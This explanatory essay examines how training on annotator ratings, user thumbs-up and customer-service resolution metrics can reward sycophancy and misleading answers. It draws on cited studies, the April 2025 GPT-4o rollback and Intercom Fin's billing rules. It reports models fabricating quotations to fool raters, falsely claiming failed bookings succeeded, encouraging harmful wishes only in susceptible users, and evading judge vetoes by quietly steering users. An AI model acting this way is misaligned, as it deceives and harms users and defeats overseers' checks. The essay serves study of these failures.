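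Training doesn't always increase agreement when most raters prefer it. Under weak optimisation, the effect depends on the average log-odds of raters preferring the agreeing answer to the correcting one, so a few strong preferences can outweigh many mild ones. If raters favour agreement 60 to 40 in nine pairs out of ten, and favour correction 99 to 1 in the tenth, the average is slightly negative and training reduces agreement. A reviewer who counts only how often agreement wins could therefore wrongly expect training to increase it.

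Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user states a false belief, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. As N grew, best-of-N sampling made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest. An average over all questions would hide the fact that the same reward model can encourage correction on some questions and agreement on others.

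They also conjecture that the problem is worse when people rate answers to their own prompts, because a rater who shares the misconception will mark the correction down. They did not test this. The wide gap for Chatbot Arena on false moral claims fits the conjecture, since its voters write their own prompts, but the datasets differ in too many other ways for the comparison to settle it.

Replacing annotators with an AI judge, which Shapira and colleagues see as promising, can bring the problem back through the judge's instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write scoring rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The social-harmony rubric told the judge to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong", which penalises disclosure. They trained a small Llama model on 20 such rubrics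 and on rubrics for the opposite values. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the first set and 36.9% with the second, and it was higher with the first set for all 20 values. The researchers had picked these values because they were likely to produce the effect, and with 20 values chosen at random, the differences went in both directions.

### Sycophancy that was there before the ratings

Blaming annotators also requires evidence that models become sycophantic during preference training. Developers usually start by pre-training a *base model* on large amounts of text. *Supervised fine-tuning* then trains it to imitate example answers, and preference training teaches it to favour preferred answers over rejected ones. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used three benchmarks to measure sycophancy after each stage in three small open model families (SmolLM3,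 OLMo 3 and Tülu 3).

Most of the sycophancy appeared before the preference stage. In all nine comparisons, the sycophancy score after supervised fine-tuning was at least 92% of the score after the preference stage. The preference stage raised the score in four comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average, and lowered it in four others. The largest late increase, 11.7 points for OLMo 3 on a test of opinions, came from a later stage that rewards checkable answers.

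This does not rule out the annotators' influence. Yang and colleagues point out that larger models wrote many of the fine-tuning examples, and that those models had already been through preference training. Annotators' preferences could have entered this way. In the preference data, the chosen answers also scored higher than the rejected ones on an internal measure of sycophancy in all three families.

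Three of the four increases were in OLMo 3, but *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reaches a different conclusion about that model family. It finds that sycophancy emerges in the preference stage. Fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone produced less than half of the increase, while six methods that also use the rejected answers matched or exceeded the full increase. The paper attributes the effect to a sycophantic teacher model that transmits its sycophancy through neutral data, so it is stronger evidence about the training method than about what raters prefer.

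Some of the disagreement comes from counting different behaviours as sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions. When the prompt included someone's claim about the answer, every base model already shifted towards it, and shifted further for a professor than for an unreliable source. Base models rarely dropped a correct answer when the user objected without giving a reason or an alternative, but every later version did so more often than its base model. Later training also makes models firmer in their answers, so a simple count of changed answers can hide how much weight a model gives to the user's claim.

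An objective can be at fault for failing to remove a behaviour it didn't create. Sharma and colleagues noted that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, and argued that a reward model which strongly discouraged sycophancy should have trained it out, but the sycophancy remained. Annotator approval looks like a weak and uneven source of sycophancy, and an unreliable way to remove sycophancy that a model already has.

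### Wrong answers that raters accept

Raters can be misled by more than their preference for agreement. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on approval makes wrong answers harder to catch. They used tasks with known correct answers so they could check whether the answers people approved were right.

The reading task came from QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. One version used a reward model built from people's judgements of such arguments, and another used a general reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes. The programming task came from APPS, a set of coding problems with an average of 34 automatic tests each. In a pilot study, human evaluators wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program,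 so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests. This reward correlated more strongly with human verdicts (0.59) than true correctness did (0.49).

After training, 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which. Readers could see the passage and had three minutes per question. Programmers had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

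| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. The last column gives the paper's main results, increases of 24.1 percentage points on QuALITY and 18.3 on APPS. That column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Error rates rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of raters in the three settings, so a few gullible raters don't explain the result. Raters didn't try less hard either, and programmers spent slightly longer on the outputs from after training (558 seconds, up from 540).

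The raters' comments and the outputs show how training changed the model. Before training, its made-up evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and some arguments switched from defending one answer to defending the other. Afterwards, the fabricated quotations and statistics fitted the answer, and the arguments stayed consistent. Wrong programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied on their own short tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the official tests but every test the evaluator wrote. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests, but programs like it typically failed the evaluator's first test.

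Wen and colleagues also trained models to maximize true correctness instead of simulated approval. Correctness rose, and raters' acceptance of wrong outputs rose far less than under the approval-based rewards. On the reading task, the explanations became unconvincing, and raters more often marked themselves unsure. The rest of the training was much the same, which suggests that the reward caused the difference.

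### A grader that never saw the story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that the QuALITY setup gave training little chance to reward accuracy. The reward model received the question, the possible answers and the argument, but not the story, so it couldn't tell a real quotation from an invented one. The original paper's appendix lists these inputs, but its main text doesn't discuss what the story's absence means for the result.

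The model being trained also had too little information, because the code cut each story to its first 482 tokens. Chandna and colleagues showed GPT-4o the full and shortened versions, and it judged that the shortened one no longer settled the question in 88.6% of training examples and 86.4% of validation examples. The honest response would often have been that the excerpt did not contain the answer, but the task required the model to pick an answer and defend it, and the objective could not reward it for disclosing the gap. In reruns, the trained models gave the same letter about 98% of the time, regardless of the question.

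The fault was milder in the programming task, where roughly a third of the problem descriptions were cut short and programs could not exceed 384 tokens. The critics suggest that the token limit may have encouraged dense code, which would explain some of the loss of readability. They did not rerun this task.

A rerun of the QuALITY experiment with the general reward model first reproduced the original pattern, in which reward rose while accuracy fell. Later changes gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. The reward model's instructions were also rewritten to describe a check on whether each quotation appeared in the story.

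| Run | Story available | Accuracy | Reward rises while accuracy falls? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original setup | Cut for the model, absent for the grader | About 52% → 50% | Yes |
| Newer model and prompts, full story | Complete for both | 49% → 72% | No |
| Newer model and prompts, cut story | Cut for the model, absent for the grader | Stayed near chance | No |

The last row complicates the explanation. Restoring the story accounts for most of the gain in accuracy, since the newer model learned little without it. But the harmful pattern disappeared before Chandna and colleagues restored the story, so the newer model or the new prompts must have removed it. They did not test those two changes separately. They also did not repeat the human study, so nobody has measured whether people would catch the repaired model's remaining errors. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an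 incentive to mislead, and dispute only how much this experiment reveals about standard practice.

In their published reply, the original researchers say the limited information was deliberate. They wanted to simulate flawed supervision, and they argue that real raters with little time cannot check every claim against a long article. They add that popular training software commonly shortens inputs, and that they never prompted, fine-tuned or rewarded the model to deceive people. The critics answer that the earlier debate experiments cited as a precedent gave judges other help, such as a tool that verified quotations.

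The reply is convincing about intent but less convincing about realism. This reward model could not check any quotations, whereas a rater with three minutes and the passage can check at least one, so the 24-point increase is a poor estimate of what ordinary RLHF does. The human measurements still hold after the re-examination. They show, as the training curves could not, that the arguments the model learned to use to persuade a grader without access to the story also misled people who had access.

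The grader's ability to tell right from wrong explains more of these results than whether the grader is human. Training on true correctness improved accuracy, as did training with the full story. The crowd-workers in the misconception study were less reliable on harder questions, which they could not look up. As the theory of partial observation predicts, raters can reward accuracy only as far as they can detect it, and beyond that point an answer can earn a high rating by being persuasive.

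Before paying for any ratings, a team can check whether annotators and the reward model will have enough information to determine the answer. For a sample of tasks, it can give a capable judge exactly what the annotator will see, then exactly what the reward model will see, and ask each time whether that is enough. The team should also check what the model in training sees, because a model that cannot work out the answer can improve only its presentation. Where the material falls short, the team can add to it or drop the task. It can also reward the model for reporting that the answer isn't there.

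## Satisfaction scores and thumbs-up from end users

Paid annotators may accept wrong answers, but checking them is part of the job. Users seldom check a chatbot's answer, since they asked because they didn't know, and those who give it a thumbs-up have usually just read it and haven't acted on it yet. The question often concerns their own health, money or relationships, so they may want a particular answer more than a stranger would. They also choose whether to rate. Anthropic, which collects thumbs ratings for its assistant Claude, notes that people are more likely to flag exchanges that stand out as helpful or problematic, and a plausible answer with a hidden mistake may not stand out as a problem.

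Companies have reasons to train on this feedback anyway. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, point out that it is free and that pleasing users serves commercial interests. They also explain that user ratings are easier to exploit than annotator ratings. A model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge it, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. But it can learn what a user is like from the conversation being rated, and sometimes from a stored profile. Training can therefore teach a model to treat people differently according to what each will reward.

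### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the rollback, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

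OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, which measure such things as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

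A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose a flattering answer scores 2 points lower than a frank one on the primary signal and 3 points higher on the thumbs signal. If thumbs make up a share w of the total reward, flattery wins when 3w > 2(1 − w), which means when w is above 40%. At 30% the frank answer leads by half a point, and at 50% the flattering answer does. Users' tastes are the same in both cases. A team that tested the thumbs signal at a low weight would find no harm, and could then cross the threshold by adding some other change that also diluted the primary signal. (OpenAI has not published its actual weights.)

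OpenAI's checks before the launch mostly looked good. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared test questions, covered areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, but none of the evaluations used to approve a launch tracked sycophancy. The safety evaluations that could block a launch focused mostly on harm by malicious users. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new model and their results were compared with those of the existing version. These users seemed to like the new model.

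The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked because its measures, which included thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, relied on much the same user judgement as the new reward signal. If users reward flattery, a model trained on their thumbs ratings will also do well in a test that uses such ratings.

The most useful warning came from experienced OpenAI staff, who talk to each new model before launch. Some of them said that this model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. Despite these impressions, OpenAI launched the model because of the positive signals from users.

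The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let behaviour problems block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good. It also planned an opt-in early testing phase for users and fuller notes on each update's known limitations. In its first statement, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

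The incident is good evidence that a company can train on thumbs ratings, test with them and still miss the resulting shift in the model's behavior, but it is weaker evidence about how much the ratings contributed to that shift. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says only that user feedback likely amplified the shift. It published no comparison of the update with and without the thumbs signal.

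### Training on nothing but simulated ratings

Williams and Carroll's team isolated the effect of ratings by making them the only reward. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that already had safety training, and built four settings in which they expected problems.

| Setting | What the simulated user brings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | A strong wish to do something harmful, such as gambling, drinking or stealing | To encourage the wish |
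| Booking help | A request for a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, which fails out of the user's sight | To claim success, discourage the booking or carry on as if nothing had happened |
| Advice on an action | Uncertainty about a harmful step, such as trying smoking | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead |
| Political questions | A question that reveals the user's views | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

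A second language model played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then trained the model with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which makes good examples more likely and bad ones less likely without needing two answers to the same prompt. The updated model held the next batch of conversations, and the cycle repeated until the ratings stopped rising.

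Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. In one therapy-style conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery habit asked whether it was all right to sell medication from work to pay for tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and described the theft as borrowing. Models from Google's Gemma-2 family, including one with 27 billion parameters, showed the same general pattern.

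The booking setting effectively tests disclosure, since the tool fails every time, whatever the model tells the user. Simulated users tended to give low ratings when the model mentioned the error and high ratings when it falsely reported success. The model can never earn a good rating by completing the booking, and Williams and colleagues accept that constant failure is unrealistic. But when a booking failed in a real service, users would also be rating either an admitted error or a false report of success, provided that they rated the conversation before they discovered the truth.

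### When only 2% of users are susceptible

It is much less plausible that everyone would reward bad advice about addiction or theft, so Williams and colleagues created two kinds of user for the therapy-style setting. Background notes described some users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and these users rewarded it for encouraging their harmful wishes. Users described as independent rewarded sound advice.

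Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. This follows from the objective, because harmful encouragement earns more reward from susceptible users but less from everyone else, so the model gets the most reward by telling the two groups apart.

The model also learned to distinguish susceptible users without a note calling them gullible. In further runs, where half the users were susceptible, the researchers replaced the note with a favourite colour, red for susceptible users and blue for the others. The model learned the pattern faster than it had with the note, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made it more careful. In another run, the two groups opened with identical messages, so only the rest of the conversation could distinguish them. The model behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations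 with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others.

This kind of targeting doesn't show up in averages. After training with 2% susceptible users, the model scored the same on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity as before. Reading a random sample may not help much either. A reviewer who reads 50 conversations has about a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of seeing none with a susceptible user.

### What safety training and AI judges fixed

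One of the two remedies the researchers tried was to mix standard safety data into every round, including the HH-RLHF comparisons that annotator studies have examined. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy-style setting, even when safety data made up 75% of the training examples. It did raise the model's scores on the public tests, which made the safety improvement look larger than it was.

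The other safeguard was to have GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, read each conversation and veto harmful ones before training. Four versions of the veto often reduced harm, but none was clearly the best. In the booking setting, the veto stopped the model being trained from learning to falsely claim that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. A judge model is less likely to veto that than a false confirmation, and a user is less likely to notice it.

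The judges detected open encouragement of drug use or violence but had trouble with subtle cases in general, and often missed the steering in the booking and advice settings. Removing the conversations they detected wasn't always enough, because a model could still become consistently harmful by training on borderline conversations that had passed. Adding a veto to repair an objective therefore mainly changes which failures go unnoticed, unless the judge has access to the failed tool call and can identify why the reply omits it.

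The models' written reasoning was no more reliable. When a trained model was allowed to reason privately before answering, it almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. Training had not used such reasoning, so the justifications were a side effect of rewarding the answers.

All the ratings in these experiments were simulated. The experiments show what training does if some users rate in this way, but not how many real users do. The researchers also had a satisfaction score for every conversation. Real users rate only when they choose to, so a small group might have less influence on training than in the simulation.

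### What real Claude users rated highly

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for *disempowerment potential*, meaning that a conversation could lead a user to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values. A smaller model first removed plainly irrelevant conversations, such as technical work, and Claude Opus 4.5 then graded the rest from none to severe. More than 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's.

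Severe cases were rare. About 1 in 1,300 conversations had the potential to severely distort the user's beliefs, 1 in 2,100 their value judgements, and 1 in 6,000 their actions. In the first group, the model seldom invented facts. More often it endorsed what the user already suspected, such as a conspiracy by relatives or colleagues, and left out the reasons for doubt.

To see how users felt about such exchanges, the researchers graded a separate set of 563,612 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were thumbs-up. For each of the three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher thumbs-up rate than this.

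The results differed when a conversation contained signs that the harm had happened. Users who had adopted a false belief still gave more thumbs-up than average. Users who had acted on the model's advice against their own values, typically by sending a message it had drafted, gave far fewer. The second finding is less informative than it looks, because the grading instructions generally counted an action only if the user regretted it and connected it to the AI, and people who say they regret following advice are likely to rate it badly. The instructions didn't require regret for false beliefs, and most users who had adopted one continued to believe it.

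Together, the two results suggest that thumbs ratings record only the harm a user has noticed. One of OpenAI's remedies, giving more weight to long-term satisfaction, should therefore help with a message that a user regrets a day later, but not with a belief that the user never gives up.

The monthly share of thumbs-up ratings rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025, so a team that watched only this score would have seen an improvement. Over roughly the same time, disempowerment potential became more common in the rated conversations. Sharma and colleagues can't say why, and nothing here shows that one trend caused the other. More vulnerable people may have started giving ratings, or better models may have produced fewer simple failures to complain about.

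They also tested whether a reward model would pass the users' preference on to an assistant. They wrote 360 conversations that invited a disempowering reply, generated 32 replies to each, and used a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to select among them. This left the share of disempowering replies almost unchanged, whereas selecting by raw thumbs-up ratings might have increased it.

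"Potential" also covers much ordinary help. In one test conversation, a tired user with a deadline, who hadn't eaten by early afternoon, asked the assistant to decide what to do next. The reward model scored two replies, both of which advised eating first. It gave 0.84 to the one with direct instructions and −0.14 to the one that handed the decision back to the user. The grader marked the direct reply as disempowering, though it is hard to see how it left the user worse off. So some of the extra thumbs-up in the Claude data may have gone to replies that deserved them.

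### Trust in a model that takes the user's side

The Claude data can't show how the same people would have rated a franker answer. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested this by assigning answers at random. They first found that eleven widely used models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models also sided with the poster 51% of the time, on average, across 2,000 Reddit posts where the forum's community had judged the poster to be in the wrong.

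Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States then compared AI replies that affirmed the user's behaviour with replies that disapproved of it. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from the forum and read a single reply. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model over eight rounds. The table gives the estimated effect of the affirming replies, in points on seven-point scales.

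| Experiment | People | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends | Quality rating | Likelihood of returning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined dilemma, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

Participants also trusted the affirming model 6 to 9% more in the experiments with the style variation and the live chat. They rated its competence and integrity higher. Telling people that a reply came from an AI lowered their opinion of the reply but did not reduce its effect on their judgement.

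The affirming replies may have had this effect partly because they were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's point of view. Participants had little chance of noticing the omission, and they described the affirming and disapproving models as objective or fair about equally often.

The comparison probably overstates how much people prefer sycophancy to a fair answer. For the live chat, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025, preprint) instructed one model to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable. Participants discussed their own conflicts, and nobody had established who was right, so some of the difference in ratings may reflect a dislike of blanket condemnation. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and explain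 that people often read neutral replies as approval.

### What user ratings do catch

The evidence on user ratings includes studies with real people and a controlled training experiment without them, but no study that trained a model on real people's ratings.

| Evidence | Who gave the ratings | Whether a model trained on them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Real ChatGPT users | Yes, mixed with other signals and changes |
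| Williams and colleagues | A language model playing users | Yes, with no other reward in the main runs |
| Sharma and colleagues | Real Claude users who chose to rate | Not as part of the study |
| Cheng and colleagues | Recruited participants in an experiment | No |

Users do catch failures they can see. OpenAI still describes thumbs data as often useful, because "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong". Programmers can tell within minutes when code doesn't run. Software development made up a shrinking share of rated conversations in the Claude data, and the researchers suggest that better models may have given programmers less to report. Users also marked Claude down when its advice had led to something they regretted. Feedback from ChatGPT's users helped OpenAI recognise the sycophancy problem within a weekend of full release.

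These successes all depend on the user finding out the result. A satisfaction score may be a reasonable proxy for questions where the result is quick and visible. It is a poor one for advice about other people, for beliefs the user already holds, and for actions the assistant takes that the user can't see. A reviewer can sort a product's conversations into these categories before deciding whether thumbs-up ratings should contribute to the reward.

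Developers also need to interpret a thumbs-down before training on it. In the booking simulation, the model that admitted the error received the low ratings. A real user who learns that a flight booking has failed may also give a thumbs-down out of annoyance, and the rating alone doesn't show whether the user objected to the failure or to being told about it.

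## Complaint, containment and escalation counts in customer service

Besides ratings such as a thumbs-down, which depend on customers being willing to click, customer-service teams use counts based on what customers do next. Complaints and requests for a person count against the system, while a customer who makes neither usually counts in its favour, even if they left because they had given up.

### How each rate scores a customer who gives up

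The *containment rate* is the share of conversations that end without reaching a human agent. The *escalation rate* is the share that the system passes to a human, so in a simple service the two add up to 100%. The *deflection rate* is the share of requests that the chatbot spares staff from handling. Companies have to estimate this rate because nobody can observe what a customer would have done without the chatbot, and the easiest way is to count every contained conversation as deflected. The *resolution rate* is meant to be the share of problems solved, but a company seldom sees what happens to a problem after the chat ends, so the rate depends on a rule for what counts as solved.

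Suppose 100 customers contact an assistant. It solves 40 of their problems, and 15 of those customers say so. Another 25 reach a human, and 35 get a useless answer and give up. The last column of the table shows the results if the assistant instead admits it can't help those 35 and passes them to a human.

| Measure | A customer who gives up counts as | 35 give up | The 35 reach a human |
|---|---|---|---|
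| Problems the assistant solved | Unsolved | 40% | 40% |
| Containment rate | Contained | 75% | 40% |
| Deflection rate, by the easy estimate | Deflected | 75% | 40% |
| Escalation rate (lower looks better) | Not escalated | 25% | 60% |
| Resolution rate, counting silence | Resolved | 75% | 40% |
| Resolution rate, confirmations only | Not resolved | 15% | 15% |

The assistant solves the same 40 problems whether or not it makes the admission, so the comparison tests disclosure. Every rate except the last penalises the admission, even though it gets 35 more people to someone who might help them. The last rate counts only confirmations and is the same in both cases. A complaint count would also miss the 35 who gave up, unless they complained somewhere. A public body that waits for complaints before it acts would miss such people in the same way.

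Companies have good reason to track these rates, since each handover takes staff time. Tracking them causes trouble when companies treat staff time saved as a measure of problems solved.

### How Fin charges for a silent customer

Fin, the customer-service software company formerly called Intercom, publishes rules for when a conversation with its AI agent, also called Fin, counts as a success. A business pays $0.99 for each *outcome*, at most once per conversation. The most familiar outcome is a resolution, which can be confirmed or assumed. A resolution is *confirmed* when the customer replies with something like "that helped". It is *assumed* when the customer leaves after the agent's last answer without asking for more help, and 24 hours of silence is enough.

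Under the explicit rules for frustrated customers, the business pays if the customer gets an answer and leaves, but not if the customer asks for a person or Fin detects the frustration and hands the conversation over, as it does by default.

Take a hypothetical 100 wrong answers, after which 70 customers leave silently and 30 ask for more help. Intercom earns 70 × $0.99 = $69.30. If Fin had instead admitted that it couldn't answer and handed over all 100, Intercom would have earned nothing. (This charges every outcome separately. One of the plans costs $49 a month and includes the first 50 resolutions.)

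More generally, if a share q of customers leave silently after a wrong answer, and a share r of those later get the charge reversed, the average revenue is

revenue per wrong answer = $0.99 × q × (1 − r).

If q is 70% and r is zero, a wrong answer earns about 69 cents, while a right answer earns the full 99 cents if the customer either confirms it or leaves. A wrong answer therefore earns 69 cents more than handing over, but a right answer earns only 30 cents more than a wrong one. That 30-cent difference shrinks as customers become less likely to protest.

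Intercom does earn money from some handovers. A business can write a *Procedure*, a set of steps for Fin to follow, that ends by passing the customer to a person. Intercom charges $0.99 each time Fin completes such a Procedure, so it would earn $99 from 100 of these handovers, more than it would earn from the wrong answers. The zero in the example applies to handovers that Fin makes by default or under rules covering the client's whole account.

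The money also goes to Intercom, not to the model, and Intercom needs its clients to renew. Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes* explains how a client can find every conversation it paid for, so a client who doubts the count can read those conversations.

### What the safeguards catch

Intercom deducts a resolution if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help, even in a later billing period. If 20 of the 70 silent customers came back, the wrong answers would earn $49.50 instead of $69.30. This rule catches some failures that thumbs ratings miss, because a customer who discovers days later that an answer was wrong can still undo the resolution, but only by returning to the same conversation.

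Under another rule, Intercom records no resolution and charges nothing if Fin asks a clarifying question and the customer never replies. Without this rule, Intercom could earn money when Fin asked questions until customers gave up. But the rule also means that when a customer is about to leave, Intercom earns 99 cents if Fin guesses at an answer, whereas it earns nothing if Fin asks a question. A good question may still lead to a right answer, so guessing doesn't always earn more, but it does with customers who have little patience left.

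Default escalation on frustration is probably the most useful safeguard for customers, since it gets them help as well as cancelling the charge. It only works if Fin detects the frustration, which it can't do when a customer closes the window without expressing any. Intercom advises clients to set their own escalation rules so that fewer frustrated customers are counted as assumed resolutions.

Fin also has to interpret what customers type. Intercom's *Was that helpful?* (2025) acknowledges that mistaking a bad experience for a good one could leave a person without help and result in an unfair charge to the client. The company trained a small model on 900,000 interactions to classify such replies. The small model agreed with about 97% of the feedback labels from the larger language model then doing the job, but it missed roughly 9% of the messages that the larger model had labelled negative.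 These figures compare one model with another, so they don't show how often either misread the customer.

Some of the remaining gaps are in the rules themselves. Under both sets of rules, the client is not charged if a customer explicitly asks for a human. But Sher describes an exception for clients who have told Fin to collect information before a handover. If a customer has received an answer, asks for a person and then stops replying without supplying the information, the conversation still counts as resolved, and the client pays the same as if the customer had got the help they wanted.

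A reply from the client's own staff doesn't cancel the charge either, unless the customer has asked for more help. At an event in May 2025, Intercom announced that such a reply would cancel the charge. When a client welcomed the change on the company's forum (bosbeest, 2025, *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*), Intercom replied that the announcement had been a mistake. If a staff member steps in because Fin's answer was wrong, that is good evidence of a failure, but it doesn't affect the count. One argument for this rule is that a client could otherwise avoid every charge by adding a short reply to each conversation.

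### What clients found when they checked

The same client had looked through four weeks of tickets. Fin had taken part in 40 and marked 16 as resolved, a rate of 40%. The client judged that 9 of the 16 weren't solved at all, which leaves 7 of 40, or 17.5%.

By contrast, another client reported in *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel*, a forum thread started by evidueMaker (2026), that its audits typically found only a handful of conversations a month, out of roughly 2,000, that counted as resolved while the customer was still struggling. In most of these, the client thought that Fin had given a good answer and the customer had ignored or disliked it. Some customers had dropped the conversation and returned through a separate channel, where they escalated at once.

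These reports can't establish how common the problem is. Both come from people who chose to post and who judged their own tickets, and the first covers only 16 resolved conversations. They suggest that the gap varies widely between clients. Another user in the thread worked with a product where more than half of the cases came from user error or unread documentation, and considered deflection more important than resolution there. This user had still occasionally seen Fin mark a conversation as resolved while the customer was clearly struggling, and attributed this to bad configuration.

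evidueMaker, who was thinking of building an auditing product, had asked whether anyone had compared Fin's log with email and phone records to count the customers who came back another way. Even knowing whether the figure was closer to 2% or 20% would have helped. Nobody who replied gave a rate. Intercom's own reporting doesn't cover other companies' channels, so a client who wants to audit the silent cases has to match the records itself.

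The thread also raised a case in which a customer's confirmation is no better evidence than silence. Fin can carry out actions such as refunds and cancellations. If it tells a customer that a refund is on its way, the customer, like the simulated users in the booking experiment, may leave happy whether or not the refund went through. The customer might well type "thanks", which would count as a confirmed resolution. A reward that checked each claim against the billing system would catch a false one, but neither kind of resolution includes that check.

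### What trained the Apex models

A billing rule gives a company an incentive, but it becomes a training objective only if the company uses the billed outcomes as a reward in training. The public evidence doesn't establish that Intercom did this.

In March 2026, Intercom replaced the outside model that wrote Fin's answers with its own, Apex 1.0. According to Fin's *The age of vertical models is here*, Apex was soon handling almost all of its English-language chat and email. VentureBeat reported that Intercom had built "reinforcement learning systems grounded in real resolution outcomes". The quoted wording is the reporter's paraphrase, and the article doesn't specify whether a customer's silence counted as a resolution.

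Fergal Reid, Intercom's chief AI officer, had described the company's methods more fully about a month earlier on the podcast Chain of Thought. His team had built a "resolution model", which estimates whether an answer has resolved the customer's question. The team used this estimate in reinforcement learning, along with measures of the answer's length and use of bullet points, and judgments from other language models. When the interviewer asked whether the team trained on customers' actual resolutions, Reid answered "not directly", because the training happens offline, away from live customers.

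Reid described the resolution model as a stand-in for the real signal from customers. What it learned therefore depends on how its training data treated silent customers. In a simple illustration, 40 of every 100 customers who get a right answer confirm it and 60 leave silently. Of every 100 who get a wrong answer, 30 ask for more help and 70 leave silently. A confirmation earns 1, and a request for help or a handover earns 0.

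| How the reward treats silence | Average for a right answer | Average for a wrong answer | Handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a success | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| As a failure | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Left out of the data | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

Counting silence as success creates the same incentive as the billing rule. The other two choices remove the reward for a plainly wrong answer, but they still favour guessing over a handover, because a guess might be right and scores no worse than a handover if it is wrong. Treating silence as failure also encourages the system to seek thanks from customers, since 60 out of 100 right answers would otherwise get no credit.

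A learned model can separate good answers from bad ones better than any of these rules if it detects wrong answers that customers accepted. But if it learns only to predict how customers react, it will repeat their mistakes.

Intercom has not published how the resolution model treats silence, or the full reward that trained Apex. Whether assumed resolutions counted is therefore not public. The company's other pages narrow the question only a little:

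- An early notice from Fin promised models that learn from "every successful resolution", without defining success.
- Doyle (2025), in *AI model training and fine-tuning*, states that the training data come from Fin's conversations and exclude those between clients' staff and customers. That would leave out a later exchange in which a staff member finds that Fin was wrong.
- Fin AI Group, the company's research team, lists supervised fine-tuning and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores several answers to the same prompt against each other. GRPO works with any reward, so the name doesn't reveal which one Intercom used.
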